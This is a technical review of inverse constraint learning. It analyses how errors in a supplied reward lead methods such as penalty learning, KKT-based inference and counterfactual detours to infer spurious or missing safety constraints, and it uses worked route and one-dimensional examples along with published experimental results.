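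Which errors the penalty can absorb also depends on the set of candidate costs. In their single-task experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to keep below a speed limit or stay on one side of a line, and they allowed only costs that were linear in its speed or position. Such a cost can't absorb a missing preference for scenery, so the learner's behaviour wouldn't match the demonstrator's. But it can absorb an error that resembles the constraint. If a driver dislikes the noise of high speed and the supplied reward omits this, the error grows with speed, and the method may infer a speed limit lower than the real one.

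Often, p* + e is only one of many solutions. If the driver always takes the best permitted route, any penalty above 1 on A explains the preference for B, and overrating D by less than 3 requires no penalty. Kim and colleagues note that when two constraints differ only in states the demonstrator never visits, it isn't clear how to choose between them. A demonstrator who acts somewhat randomly reveals more. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe conditions under which such behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping, meaning bonuses and deductions that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. They also show that even this partial guarantee can fail when there are safety constraints.

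### Using the penalty on a new task

On the original commute, the wrong penalties do no damage because the wrong reward offsets them, but a new task removes that offset. Suppose an agent always takes the highest-scoring route and receives a correct reward for the new task. This reward values one route at 5, perhaps because a customer lives there, and keeps the driver's original values for the other routes.

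| New task | Penalties learned from | Score of the route worth 5 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is worth 5 | Correct reward | 5 | D, correctly |
| D is worth 5 | Reward that overrated D | 1 | B, avoiding an allowed route |
| A is worth 5 | Correct reward | 1 | B, correctly |
| A is worth 5 | Reward that underrated A | 5 | A, a forbidden route |

An agent that chooses with the exponential probabilities used earlier makes the same mistakes, but not on every trip. The spurious penalty cuts its use of D from 93% of trips to 21%, and the missing penalty raises its use of A from 21% to 93%.

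That 21% occurs even with the correct penalty, because reward can outweigh a penalty but not a ban. If A were worth more than 6 on the new task, even the agent that always picks the best score would take it. Hugessen and colleagues avoid this by transferring the learned cost as a constraint and fitting a new λ for each task. They say the method is then no less transferable than methods that model the constraint explicitly.

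Refitting λ does not repair either reward error. If the learned cost on A is zero, no value of λ can penalize A. If the learned cost on D is positive and the cap is zero, the new weight enforces the spurious constraint on D as firmly as it would a true one, so the agent must avoid D however much reward the new task gives for it.

### What the safety guarantee needs

Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for the single-task game, Theorem 3.1. It says that at least one cost function among those the algorithm tries will produce a policy π whose cost satisfies

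J(π, c*) ≤ J(πE, c*) + ε̄T

and whose reward satisfies

J(πE, r) ≤ J(π, r).

Here c* is the true cost and T is the number of steps in the task. ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, which measures how much better the best single cost function, chosen in hindsight, would have separated the learner from the demonstrator. Standard algorithms drive ε̄ towards zero over many rounds. The theorem guarantees a policy that is at worst slightly less safe than the demonstrator and earns at least as much reward.

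The proof of the safety half takes three steps. By the definition of regret, the best cost in hindsight separates the learner's policies from the demonstrator by at most ε̄T more, on average, than the costs actually chosen. The true cost is one of the candidates, so it can't separate them more than the best one does. And each policy had to incur no more of the chosen cost than the demonstrator, so the chosen costs contribute zero or less. It follows that the learner's average excess of true cost is at most ε̄T, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. (One line of the printed proof reverses this difference, but the theorem states it the right way round.)

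None of these steps uses the value of the reward or assumes that the demonstrator maximised it. The supplied reward influences which policies the learner tries, but the bound holds for any of them, so the safety half of the theorem holds even if the supplied reward is wrong. Kim and colleagues nearly make this point in their acknowledgements, where they thank a reviewer for noticing that the demonstrator need not be the best safe policy. The bound requires a training procedure that enforces the chosen limit and a set of candidate costs that includes the true one.

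The example agrees with the theorem. When A is underrated, the method learns no penalty. The learner still takes A on 3.4% of trips, exactly as often as the driver, so it is as safe as the driver on this commute.

The reward half holds for a simple reason. The demonstrator's own policy always satisfies the limit, so the best policy within the limit can't earn less. But the reward in question is the supplied one. Rewriting the inequality in terms of the demonstrator's reward gives

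J(π, r_dem) ≥ J(πE, r_dem) − [ J(π, e) − J(πE, e) ].

The learner can fall short of the demonstrator by as much as its total reward error exceeds the demonstrator's. If the error is never more than 0.1 per step in either direction, the shortfall over 1,000 steps could reach 200 points, with the learner's reward overstated by 100 and the demonstrator's understated by 100.

Such a shortfall can occur when the candidate costs can't express the error. Suppose the method may penalise only A, and the supplied reward overrates D by 4 points. A learner that maximises this reward will use D on nearly every trip. It breaks no rule and satisfies both halves of the theorem, but by the driver's own reward D is worth 3 points less than B. Whether this is a failure depends on the designer's purpose. Hugessen and colleagues want to replace human-managed controllers with software that performs better under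 the same safety rules. A designer with that aim may care about the supplied reward and not the old operator's preferences, in which case the guarantee covers the reward that matters to the designer.

Kim and colleagues trained their simulated demonstrators on the same reward that they gave the learner, so their experiments don't test a reward error directly. In the closest test, they added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, so the demonstrators no longer maximised the reward. The method did not recover the true constraint exactly, but the learned policy earned more than the demonstrators and was as safe, as the theorem predicts. Random noise is a gentler test than a reward error because it doesn't make the demonstrators consistently avoid the same thing.

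### Does the exact constraint matter?

Kim and colleagues call exact recovery of the constraint a "red herring" on realistic problems. A method would have to know the cost of every action in every state, including many actions that no sensible agent would try. Their sufficient condition for exact recovery requires as many distinct optimal demonstrators, each limited by the constraint, as there are state-action pairs. They argue that a learner needs reliable costs only for the states and actions it would reach by pursuing its reward.

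This is a good argument as long as the learner's rewards resemble those it trained on. Yet Kim and colleagues' opening example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates whatever its task, which requires a constraint that holds under new rewards. They write that a single-task constraint may forbid everything the demonstrator did not do and would then generalise poorly. In their maze experiment, a network that learned from one task inferred spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. The reward in that experiment was correct, so a reward error would add to an existing problem. They address this problem by using demonstrations from several tasks.

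Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a stricter requirement for rewards. A learned reward is guaranteed to work under new dynamics and new constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. They specifically warn against ignoring the constraints, learning the penalised reward r − p, and expecting it to transfer.

Qadri and colleagues find that the method does not recover the constraint itself, even with a correct reward and a perfect solver. For a driver avoiding a tree, it marks as unsafe both the tree and every combination of position and speed from which a crash is unavoidable. Safe demonstrations can't distinguish the tree from these other states, because a safe driver never enters either. In a simulation with a round obstacle, the true region of unavoidable collision was larger for a sluggish vehicle than for an agile one, and the inferred constraints resembled these regions.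 An agile vehicle that used the sluggish one's constraint would avoid places where it could drive safely.

Their proof also identifies an idealised case in which a reward error makes no difference. It assumes that the learner acts randomly enough to reach every state, whatever its reward, and that the demonstrator reaches every state from which failure is avoidable. The classifier then assigns an infinite cost only to states the demonstrator never enters, and a reward error can't change which states those are. Practical programs assign finite costs, so they need a cut-off to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Qadri and colleagues limited the output to between −1 and 1 and displayed states that scored above 0.6 as unsafe. A cut-off like that can mark a route as unsafe when the driver merely dislikes it.

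### Folding the constraint into the reward

If a learned penalty is only a correction to the reward, a designer might skip the constraint and keep the corrected reward. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach inverse reward correction and compares it with learning an explicit cost.

A correction Δr is acceptable if the demonstrator is optimal under r + Δr. Yue and colleagues derive a formula for every acceptable correction. Its terms are −r, deductions for actions the demonstrator never takes, and potential-shaping adjustments. The correction therefore cancels the supplied reward and replaces it with one under which the demonstrator is optimal, so any error in the supplied reward reappears in the correction with the opposite sign. In the notation above, −(p* + e) is one acceptable correction.

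An explicit cost depends on the supplied reward only through the yes-or-no rule of the two-road example. Under Yue and colleagues' conditions, an action that the demonstrator never takes must carry extra cost exactly when its advantage is positive, meaning that it would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's behaviour. For a driver who always takes B, route A has an advantage of +1 and D has one of −3. The method would wrongly forbid D only if the reward overrated it by more than 3, and would miss A only if the reward underrated it by at least 1. Smaller errors do not change which routes are forbidden, whereas a correction can absorb errors of any size. This follows from their conditions, but their experiments do not test it because they all use a correct reward in the original environment.

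Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn the correction is lower than their bound for inferring a constraint by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. But the correction can fail when it is transferred to a changed environment. In one of their examples, an agent on a small grid can reach a goal worth 10 by a short path through a forbidden square or by a detour. Deducting 3 points at the square makes the short path worth 1.9 and the detour about 2.4, so the agent takes the detour. Yue and colleagues then raise the goal to 20 and make movement less predictable in four squares. With the same deduction, the short path is worth 6.8 and the detour about 4.0, so the agent goes through the forbidden square.

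They found the same pattern in four larger grids. The goal was worth 1 in the original environments and between 2 and 15 in the new ones, where random moves were also twice as common. The transferred corrections led to unsafe policies, while the explicit costs kept violations near zero. When they varied only the goal's reward and allowed a small amount of cost, the correction remained safe at a reward of 1.4 and failed at 1.6. They got a similar result with a simulated running robot when they increased its rewards by 10% and added noise to its observations.

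These results are consistent with Hugessen and colleagues' claim about transfer, because Yue and colleagues add the correction to the new reward at its old size, while Hugessen and colleagues would refit its weight. Explicit costs can also fail to transfer when the constraint is a cap on expected cost. Yue and colleagues give an example in which a learned cost of 0.85 works as well as the true cost of 1, because both exceed a cap equivalent to 0.8. In a new environment where the agent has a 10% chance of slipping away from the costly square, the expected costs fall to 0.765 and 0.9, so the learned cost allows a path that is still over the cap under the true cost.

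For strict bans, Yue and colleagues prove that an explicit cost keeps the agent away from any action that breaks the constraint in both environments. The proof requires that the action was worth taking under the original reward, so it does not cover a ban that a reward error has hidden. It also gives no protection against a false ban. In the four-route example, an agent with a mistaken deduction of 4 on D will use the route again once a new task values it at more than 6, while an agent with a mistaken ban on D will never use it.

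## Why errors in the reward's slope matter for methods based on optimality conditions

The driver in the earlier examples chose between a few separate routes, but a robot arm or a drone can also vary its path by any small amount. One family of methods uses this by checking how the supplied reward changes right beside the demonstrated path. If a small step to one side would have earned more reward and the demonstrator did not take it, these methods infer that a constraint blocked the step. They therefore depend on the slope of the supplied reward, meaning how fast it rises or falls with a small change in behaviour.

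### How a constraint balances the reward

These methods infer constraints using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for whether a solution is optimal under constraints. Under these conditions, the reward's slope at the demonstrator's solution must either be zero or be exactly balanced by the constraints that the solution has reached.

Let R(x) be the reward for behaviour x, and write the constraint as g(x) ≤ 0, so that g is zero on the boundary and positive in forbidden territory. Under mild technical conditions, a best permitted point comes with a number λ, the multiplier, such that

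∇R(x) = λ ∇g(x)  (stationarity)

λ g(x) = 0  (complementary slackness)

with λ ≥ 0 and g(x) ≤ 0. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which collects the slopes in every direction. Stationarity requires the constraint to balance whatever slope the reward still has. Complementary slackness means that a constraint can push only when the demonstrator is touching its boundary, since either λ or g(x) must be zero. The conditions compare x only with nearby behaviour, so they hold even for a demonstrator who has found a good path but not the best one overall.

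Ordinary optimisation solves for x given a known g. Constraint inference uses the same equations to solve for λ and g, given a recorded x and a supplied R. If R has a slope at x that the known limits can't balance, the unknown constraint has to balance it.

As before, let e be the supplied reward minus the demonstrator's reward. The demonstrator's behaviour satisfies ∇R_dem = λ*∇g*, where the stars mark the true multiplier and constraint. The learner solves the same equation with the supplied reward, which gives

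λ∇g = λ*∇g* + ∇e.

This has the same form as the earlier result for learned penalties, p = p* + e, but with slopes in place of values. Adding 100 points to the reward everywhere changes nothing, because a constant has zero slope. But an error of 0.01 sin(1000x) has a slope that reaches 10, even though the error itself never exceeds 0.01 points.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a demonstrator chooses a number x and earns −(x − target)², so the reward is highest at the target. The reward's slope is −2(x − target). The learner tries to infer an upper limit x ≤ b, so g(x) = x − b. The slope of g is 1, so the multiplier must equal the slope of the supplied reward. In every row below, the demonstrator stops at x = 2.

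| Demonstrator's target | Real limit | Supplied target | Multiplier | Inferred limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x ≤ 2 | 3 | 2 | x ≤ 2, correctly |
| 2 | none | 3 | 2 | x ≤ 2, wrongly |
| 3 | x ≤ 2 | 2 | 0 | none, wrongly |

In the second row, the demonstrator stops at 2 because they want to be there. The supplied reward still rises there, with a slope of −2(2 − 3) = 2, so the equations hold only with a multiplier of 2. Complementary slackness then puts the boundary at the demonstrator's position. In the third row, a real limit stops the demonstrator, but the supplied reward is flat there, so the multiplier is zero and the equations hold without any limit.

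The size of the error affects the multiplier but not the inferred limit. A supplied target of 2.01 gives a multiplier of only 0.02, yet the inferred limit is still x ≤ 2. In the four-route example, an error had to reach about 1.1 before it produced a spurious ban. An exact KKT test has no such tolerance, though practical programs add some to allow for rounding and imperfect demonstrations.

An error can also reverse the limit. Suppose the demonstrator wants 3 and must stay at or below 2, but the supplied target is 1. The supplied reward then has a slope of −2 at x = 2, which an upper limit can't balance because λ can't be negative. If the learner considers only upper limits, the equations have no solution, which is a useful sign that something is wrong. If it also considers lower limits, it infers x ≥ 2, which excludes every allowed value except 2 itself and permits all the forbidden ones.

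### From slopes to walls

In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) apply this reasoning to each time step of a recorded path. They assume a known cost, which in this branch of the field usually means the reward with its sign reversed. At each step, their program sets the unknown constraint's multiplier to zero and tries to satisfy stationarity using only the known limits, such as the robot's dynamics and maximum controls. If some slope is left over, they conclude that the demonstrator was touching the unknown constraint at that moment. They prove this by contradiction. If the demonstrator had not been touching it, the true multiplier would have been zero, and the known limits alone would have balanced the slope. A second calculation finds which way the boundary faces. The program then joins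 these fragments into a complete boundary by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model of a smooth function that also estimates its own uncertainty.

A common choice of cost is the sum of squared distances between successive positions. For a robot that can move freely, stationarity then requires every position to lie midway between its neighbours, so a path that touches nothing is straight and evenly spaced. On a path through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the supplied reward increases at a rate of 4 as the middle point moves straight down, so the method infers an obstacle directly below (1, 1).

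If an obstacle is there, the inference is correct. If the demonstrator went up to get a better view, the inferred obstacle does not exist. If the obstacle is real but the demonstrator likes to keep half a metre away from it, the method puts the obstacle's edge on the demonstrated path, half a metre too far out.

A reward error can also make the method infer a real wall at the wrong angle. Suppose a robot stops against a wall to its east, and the demonstrator's reward has a slope of 3 towards the east and none towards the north. If the supplied reward adds a northward slope of 1, the inferred wall is rotated by about 18 degrees. If the added slope is 3, the rotation is 45 degrees, and the method forbids open ground to the north while permitting some of the ground behind the real wall to the south-east. In their 2021 paper, Chou and colleagues show that demonstrations reveal a constraint's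 gradient only up to an unknown positive scale, which they consider acceptable because scaling doesn't rotate the boundary, but a reward error can also change the gradient's direction.

They also point out that the test misses a real boundary if crossing it would not lower the cost. This can happen even when the cost is correct, for example when a path runs straight along a wall. It also happens when the supplied reward undervalues the far side of a wall.

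*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) still uses this test and adds a way to request new demonstrations, choosing start and goal points so that the next path is likely to touch the least certain part of the boundary. For three obstacle shapes and a simulated unicycle-type robot, the maps were right at 99.6% to 100% of sampled positions, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when the start and goal points were random. The simulated demonstrators minimised the same cost that the method received, so these figures show its accuracy without reward error. If a real demonstrator always stayed half a metre away from obstacles, every requested path would bend half a metre outside the true boundary, and the extra demonstrations would make the method more certain of the wrong boundary.

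### What happens to the guarantees

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses the KKT conditions to certify individual states as safe or unsafe. The method starts with the general form of the constraint, such as a box, but not its parameters. It checks each state against every parameter setting under which all the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions. A state that is unsafe under all of these settings is guaranteed to be unsafe, and a state that is safe under all of them is guaranteed to be safe. If the settings disagree, the state's safety remains undetermined.

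They prove that both guarantees are correct when the learner knows the form of the constraint exactly. The proof relies on the true parameters being among the settings that survive the test. A wrong reward can eliminate them. (The same paper also allows for unknown parameters in the cost.)

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the demonstrator wants 2 and the real limit is x ≤ 5. If the supplied target is 3, only b = 2 satisfies the equations, so the method wrongly certifies states above 2 and up to 5 as unsafe. The error that hides a limit does less harm here. Suppose the demonstrator wants 3, the real limit is x ≤ 2 and the supplied target is 2. Every b ≥ 2 then satisfies the equations, including the true value. The method leaves states above 2 unclassified, so a planner that enters only states certified as safe would still stay within the limit.

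The learner can also certify an unsafe point as safe. Suppose it knows that there is exactly one obstacle and that it is 1 unit wide, but not where it is. The obstacle is actually between 4 and 5, and the demonstrator stops at 2 by choice. If the supplied reward has its target at 3, the learner must place the obstacle between 2 and 3, because only an obstacle there can offset the reward's slope at 2. It then certifies 4.5 as safe because it has already placed the only obstacle, even though 4.5 is inside the real one.

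When demonstrations are imperfect, the 2020 method looks for the parameters that come closest to satisfying the equations, instead of requiring an exact solution. Chou and colleagues say guarantees are hard to give in that case, because nobody knows in general how much a demonstration with a given excess cost will violate the KKT conditions.

Zhang and colleagues used one demonstration per robot to infer the furthest back each robot was allowed to go. The true limit was −3 for both. They recovered −2.98 for a simulated running robot but −2.05 for a four-legged one, which would forbid almost a full unit of permitted track. The four-legged robot's demonstrations had larger KKT imbalances, which is consistent with the larger error. The reward was correct in this experiment, but a wrong reward also makes demonstrations violate the KKT equations.

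### Adding imagined detours

The KKT conditions use only the places that the demonstrator visited, all of which are permitted, so they reveal little about states further away. Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), adds simulated detours and treats the profitable ones as examples of forbidden behaviour. This develops the idea in the 2018 method of Chou and colleagues that better-paid behaviour must break a rule. CF-KKT works as follows:

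1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict how each action changes the robot's state.
2. Take a stretch of 24 consecutive demonstrated steps and add random noise to the actions, producing 64 alternative sequences.
3. Use the network to simulate each alternative, as well as the original actions, from the same starting state.
4. Score each simulation by its total supplied reward plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its final state.
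5. Keep the alternatives that score higher than the original actions.
6. Train a second network, which represents the constraint, to give these alternatives a high average "forbidden" score while approximately satisfying the KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

The fifth step rests on Lemma 1 of their paper, the result about higher-scoring detours described earlier. For a sequence of H actions, define

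J = Σₕ γʰ r(xₕ, uₕ) + γᴴ V*(x_H)

where uₕ is the action at step h, the sum covers the H steps of the detour, and V* is the most reward that the robot can still earn from the final state without breaking a rule. If J is higher for a detour than for the demonstrated actions, at least one step of the detour breaks the constraint.

The proof no longer holds if the supplied reward differs from the demonstrator's, and we can work out how large a difference it takes to mislabel a permitted detour. If the detour and the demonstration end in the same state, the V* terms cancel, and the detour's advantage under the supplied reward is

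A_sup = A_dem + Σₕ γʰ [ e(detour, step h) − e(demonstration, step h) ].

For a permitted detour, A_dem is zero or negative, so the lemma fails whenever the detour gains more from the error than it loses under the demonstrator's own reward. Errors accumulate over the detour, so with 24 steps and the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues use, an error difference of 0.1 per step adds up to about 2.1.

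Small detours are especially likely to be wrongly labelled forbidden. Near a freely chosen best point, the demonstrator's reward is almost flat, so a small move lowers it very little, while a reward error with a slope adds reward in proportion to the move. In the second row of the one-dimensional example, moving from 2 to 2 + d loses d² under the demonstrator's reward and gains 2d from the error. The supplied reward is therefore higher at every x between 2 and 4 than at 2, and the method would label all of these points forbidden. If the supplied target were 2.1, the method would label only the points between 2 and 2.2 forbidden. The false region shrinks with the error, whereas the KKT conditions alone give x ≤ 2 in both cases.

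The 2018 method had some protection against this. When Chou and colleagues used recordings of people in a driving simulator, they treated an alternative path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human path's cost, and they assigned a graded probability to those between 90% and 100%. This margin was meant to allow for imperfect driving, but it would also absorb a small reward error. CF-KKT has no such margin, because it accepts any positive advantage.

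With the exact reward, between 92% and 100% of the retained detours broke a rule, depending on the task. The training step is less precise than the lemma, because it raises the average score of the whole detour even if only one step broke a rule. On a hopping robot, about a quarter of the states in the retained detours were permitted.

Zhang and colleagues' constraint network needed both sources of evidence to produce a usable boundary. When trained on detours alone, it ranked forbidden states above permitted ones fairly well, but its cut-off rejected every step in a separate dataset. With the KKT conditions alone, the cut-off was too lenient on four of five tasks, and on four tasks the ranking was close to chance or worse. But both calculations use the same supplied reward, so one can't be relied on to correct the other. In the second row of the example, the KKT conditions put a false limit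 at 2 and the detours add false evidence just beyond it. In the third row, neither provides evidence for a limit.

### Replacing the exact reward with a learned one

In the learned-reward test mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues used two neural networks. One matched only the exact reward's values, and the other also matched its slopes. Each network replaced the exact reward in the stationarity condition and in the scoring of detours. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of rule-breaking steps per 1,000 over ten random seeds.

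| Robot and hidden rule | Exact reward | Network fitted to values | Network fitted to values and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 2.8 ± 0.9 | 7.1 ± 13.8 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| Four-legged robot, limit on joint speeds | 15.3 ± 4.2 | 89.4 ± 40.2 | 67.0 ± 19.4 |
| Hopping robot, limit on foot angle | 17.6 ± 21.2 | 65.1 ± 26.9 | 37.3 ± 30.3 |
| Running robot, part of the track off limits | 54.3 ± 48.9 | 133.5 ± 32.7 | 51.1 ± 33.9 |
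| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 74.3 ± 56.3 | 138.0 ± 76.4 | 100.2 ± 76.5 |

Fitting only the values multiplied the average number of violations by 1.9 to 5.8. If we treat the seeds as independent, the increase is four to six standard errors on the middle three tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. The increase is about two standard errors on the walker and only one on the first task.

Fitting the slopes as well lowered average violations on every task, as expected from the KKT equations. But the improvement was clearly larger than the noise only for the running robot, where violations returned to roughly their level with the exact reward. On the second task they remained more than four times that level, possibly because detours take the robot into states where the network predicts poorly, even if its slopes are accurate near the training data.

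The experiment can't show how much of the damage came through the KKT conditions, because the same network also scored the detours. Training a network on slopes may also improve the values it predicts away from the data, which would help it select the right detours.

Counting violations also detects only missed constraints. A spurious constraint would be more likely to reduce the robot's reward. With the values-only network, the running robot's average reward rose from 2,338 to 3,126 and the walker's from 410 to 676, as expected if the method had missed part of a constraint. On the second and third tasks, average reward fell even though violations increased. Spurious constraints could explain that, but the results varied too much between seeds to be sure.

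Zhang and colleagues conclude that CF-KKT can remain effective with a learned reward if that reward preserves the local slopes. This conclusion applies to approximating a correct reward. Both networks learned from the reward that the demonstrators actually maximised, so their errors came from imperfect fitting, and the second network also needed the exact slopes as training data. A designer whose reward omits the demonstrator's dislike of lorries has no correct slopes to fit, and training a network to match that reward more closely would only reproduce its wrong slopes more accurately.

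## Which reward errors matter and which are harmless

A supplied reward can differ from the demonstrator's at every step and still lead to the right constraints, but a small error in one place can lead the method to infer a constraint that doesn't exist. The effect depends on where the error occurs and how the method compares courses of action.

### Errors that preserve the ranking

Engineers often add a progress bonus to a reward so that a learner gets feedback before it reaches the goal. Suppose they build the bonus from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

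r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Over a trajectory of T steps, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total discounted bonus is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Let Φ be minus the distance to work in kilometres. A commute that starts 10 km away then earns 10 extra points by any route, because a driver who sets off in the wrong direction loses points and regains them later. The two-road rule subtracts one route's total from another's, so the 10 points cancel. In maximum likelihood inference, these points multiply exp(R) for every route and the sum Z by the same factor, so every expected share stays the same. A bonus that rewards approaching work but deducts nothing for moving away is not potential shaping, and it gives too much reward to routes that wander back and forth.

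Some programs lose this protection. In the full KKT equations for a path, the slope of the bonus at one step cancels its slope at the previous step. Zhang and colleagues treat each step separately, because training on the full equations caused numerical failures on two tasks and collapsed the reward on the others. Without the link between steps, part of the bonus's slope generally remains, and the learned constraint may have to balance it. A learned penalty absorbs the whole bonus. The resulting policy is still correct, but anyone who reads the penalty as a record of what is prohibited will find driving towards work penalised.

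Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when three operations can turn one into the other. The operations are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, a turn on an icy road might earn 1 point if the tyres grip and −9 if they skid. If skids happen 10% of the time, the expected reward is zero, so a supplied reward of zero for both outcomes is harmless. If skids happen 20% of the time, the expected reward is −1, so the same supplied reward is 1 point too high.

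Rewards that look interchangeable often can't be converted into each other by these three operations. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, suggest the inverse of the distance to the target as an intuitive reward for a robot. The negative distance seems just as natural, but the two can rank paths differently. Suppose one path is 5, 4 and 1 metres from the target at successive steps, and another stays 3 metres away throughout. The second path ranks higher under the negative distance, with a total of −9 against −10, but lower under the inverse distance, with 1 against 1.45. If the demonstrator uses one reward and the method uses the other, the method may forbid a path that the demonstrator only considered worse.

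The strict rule depends only on which alternatives beat the demonstration, so a supplied reward can identify the best route correctly and still produce wrong constraints. If the driver in the four-route example always takes B, which is worth 2, and the supplied value of D is 2.5, route A is still the best at 3, but D now beats B and the method bans it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can tolerate this error because only the top-ranked option matters there. A constrained demonstrator's choice usually ranks below the top, and every error that moves another option past it changes the inferred constraints.

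### Rescaling the reward

Doubling every reward leaves the strict rule unchanged, and in the exact KKT equations it only doubles the multiplier. In a noisy-choice model, however, the scale of the rewards affects the predicted probability that the demonstrator takes the best option, which is why halving the rewards led to the spurious ban on D earlier.

Too small a scale can also hide real bans when there are many routes. As the scale approaches zero, all routes become equally likely. With four routes, each has a 25% share, so any unvisited route passes the 9.5% cut-off. With 20 routes, each has only 5%, so the method rejects even a correct ban on a single route.

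For a method that learns a penalty, multiplying the demonstrator's reward by k creates an error of (k − 1) times that reward. If the supplied reward is twice the driver's, the penalties become 7 on A, 2 on B, 1 on C and −1 on D. The learner then penalises the driver's favourite permitted route more than the one the driver dislikes.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a reward learner can assume any wrong level of randomness in the demonstrator's choices and still recover the right ranking of policies, because it can scale the inferred reward up or down to compensate. A constraint learner can't rescale the supplied reward, so the mismatch distorts the constraints it infers.

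### Behaviour inside and outside the demonstrations

Chou and colleagues' 2018 method divides the space into cells and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its program requires every demonstrated cell to be safe and every higher-reward trajectory to contain at least one unsafe cell, so a reward error cannot cause a demonstrated cell to be labeled unsafe. The filter in maximum likelihood inference, which McPherson and colleagues also use, prevents the same mistake.

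This filter protects only the demonstrated behaviour. If the reward underrates that behaviour, every alternative looks better by comparison, as happened when the reward left out the driver's fondness for the ridge road. The filter can also expose the error. If an overrated trajectory runs entirely through demonstrated cells, for example by joining the first half of one recording to the second half of another, Chou and colleagues' two requirements contradict each other. The program then has no solution, so the user knows that the reward is wrong or the demonstrator was not optimal.

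Neural networks offer weaker protection because training only discourages them from forbidding demonstrated states. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, note that Anwar and colleagues' method trains its network to mark demonstrated states as allowed and states visited by its own policy as forbidden. The two groups can overlap, and in Peng and Billard's two-dimensional test the method classified some demonstrated states as forbidden even though the reward was correct. Caps on average cost offer even less protection, since a demonstrated state can carry some cost as long as the demonstrator's total stays under the cap.

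Reward errors do the most harm when they affect behaviour that the supplied reward rates highly but the demonstrations never show, because no demonstration contradicts a ban on that behaviour. An error on undemonstrated behaviour does little if the behaviour's reward stays low, because the behaviour neither scores higher than the demonstration nor gains enough log-odds to pass the likelihood threshold. A designer can look for harmful errors by solving the task with only the known constraints and asking whether the demonstrator would have wanted the highest-scoring undemonstrated behaviour.

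### Demonstrators who fall short

Suppose the driver always takes C, worth 1, because he doesn't know that B, worth 2, is open. The supplied reward is correct, but the method wrongly infers that B is forbidden because B has a higher reward and the driver never takes it. A driver who knew about B but got an extra 2 points of pleasure from C would produce the same recordings and lead to the same false constraint.

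Any demonstration that falls m points short of the best permitted behaviour becomes optimal if the reward for the demonstrated behaviour is raised by at least m points, so poor performance under the original reward looks identical to perfect performance under the altered one. Occasional slips may be recognisable because they vary in direction, but a consistent mistake looks like a preference. Skalse and Abate cite a related result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner favouring the simplest joint explanation can't use one dataset to recover both a person's reward and how the person acts on it.

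In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) expect this problem in their own method, hypothesising that if the demonstrations are suboptimal, it will learn "alternative constraints" under which they become optimal. Their algorithm makes this outcome likely. Like the game described earlier, it alternates between finding the policy that earns the most supplied reward and raising the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the demonstrator's expected cost within a fixed cap.

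The loop has to remove every policy that outperforms the demonstrator, and it can do so only by adding cost. It would therefore also add cost to a policy that the supplied reward overrates. Gaurav and colleagues did not test this hypothesis directly, but they ran the method on slippery grids, where random movement makes demonstrations noisier. A little noise improved the learned constraints, but too much made them worse.

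### How much error a margin can absorb

One defence is to ignore alternatives that are only slightly better than the demonstration. In Peng and Billard's method, the demonstrations supply examples of allowed behaviour, and a trained policy generates trajectories whose status is unknown. The method treats a trajectory as evidence only if

(1 − δ) × (its total reward) ≥ the demonstration's total reward.

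The user chooses δ based on how close to optimal the demonstrator seems. In the trajectories that pass, the method treats states far from any demonstration as reliably forbidden and trains a classifier on them.

The size of margin needed for a reward error follows from this formula. Let R be the demonstration's supplied total, which must be positive, and let E be the most that the error can favour any alternative over the demonstration. If the demonstrator is optimal, no permitted alternative is really better, so none can appear better by more than E. The filter accepts only advantages of at least Rδ/(1 − δ). It therefore rejects every permitted alternative if

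δ > E / (R + E).

The table assumes that R is 100 and the demonstrator is optimal. If the demonstrator instead falls m points short of the optimum, E + m replaces E. The same margin discards evidence for real constraints.

| Margin δ | Absorbs errors below | Hides real bans that cost the demonstrator less than, if the reward rates the banned option correctly | The same, if the reward underrates that option by the error in the second column |
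|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.10 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Peng and Billard used a δ of 0 for one reaching task and 0.03 for another. Their sensitivity test varied the distance threshold but not δ, so it doesn't measure how much reward error the margin absorbs in practice.

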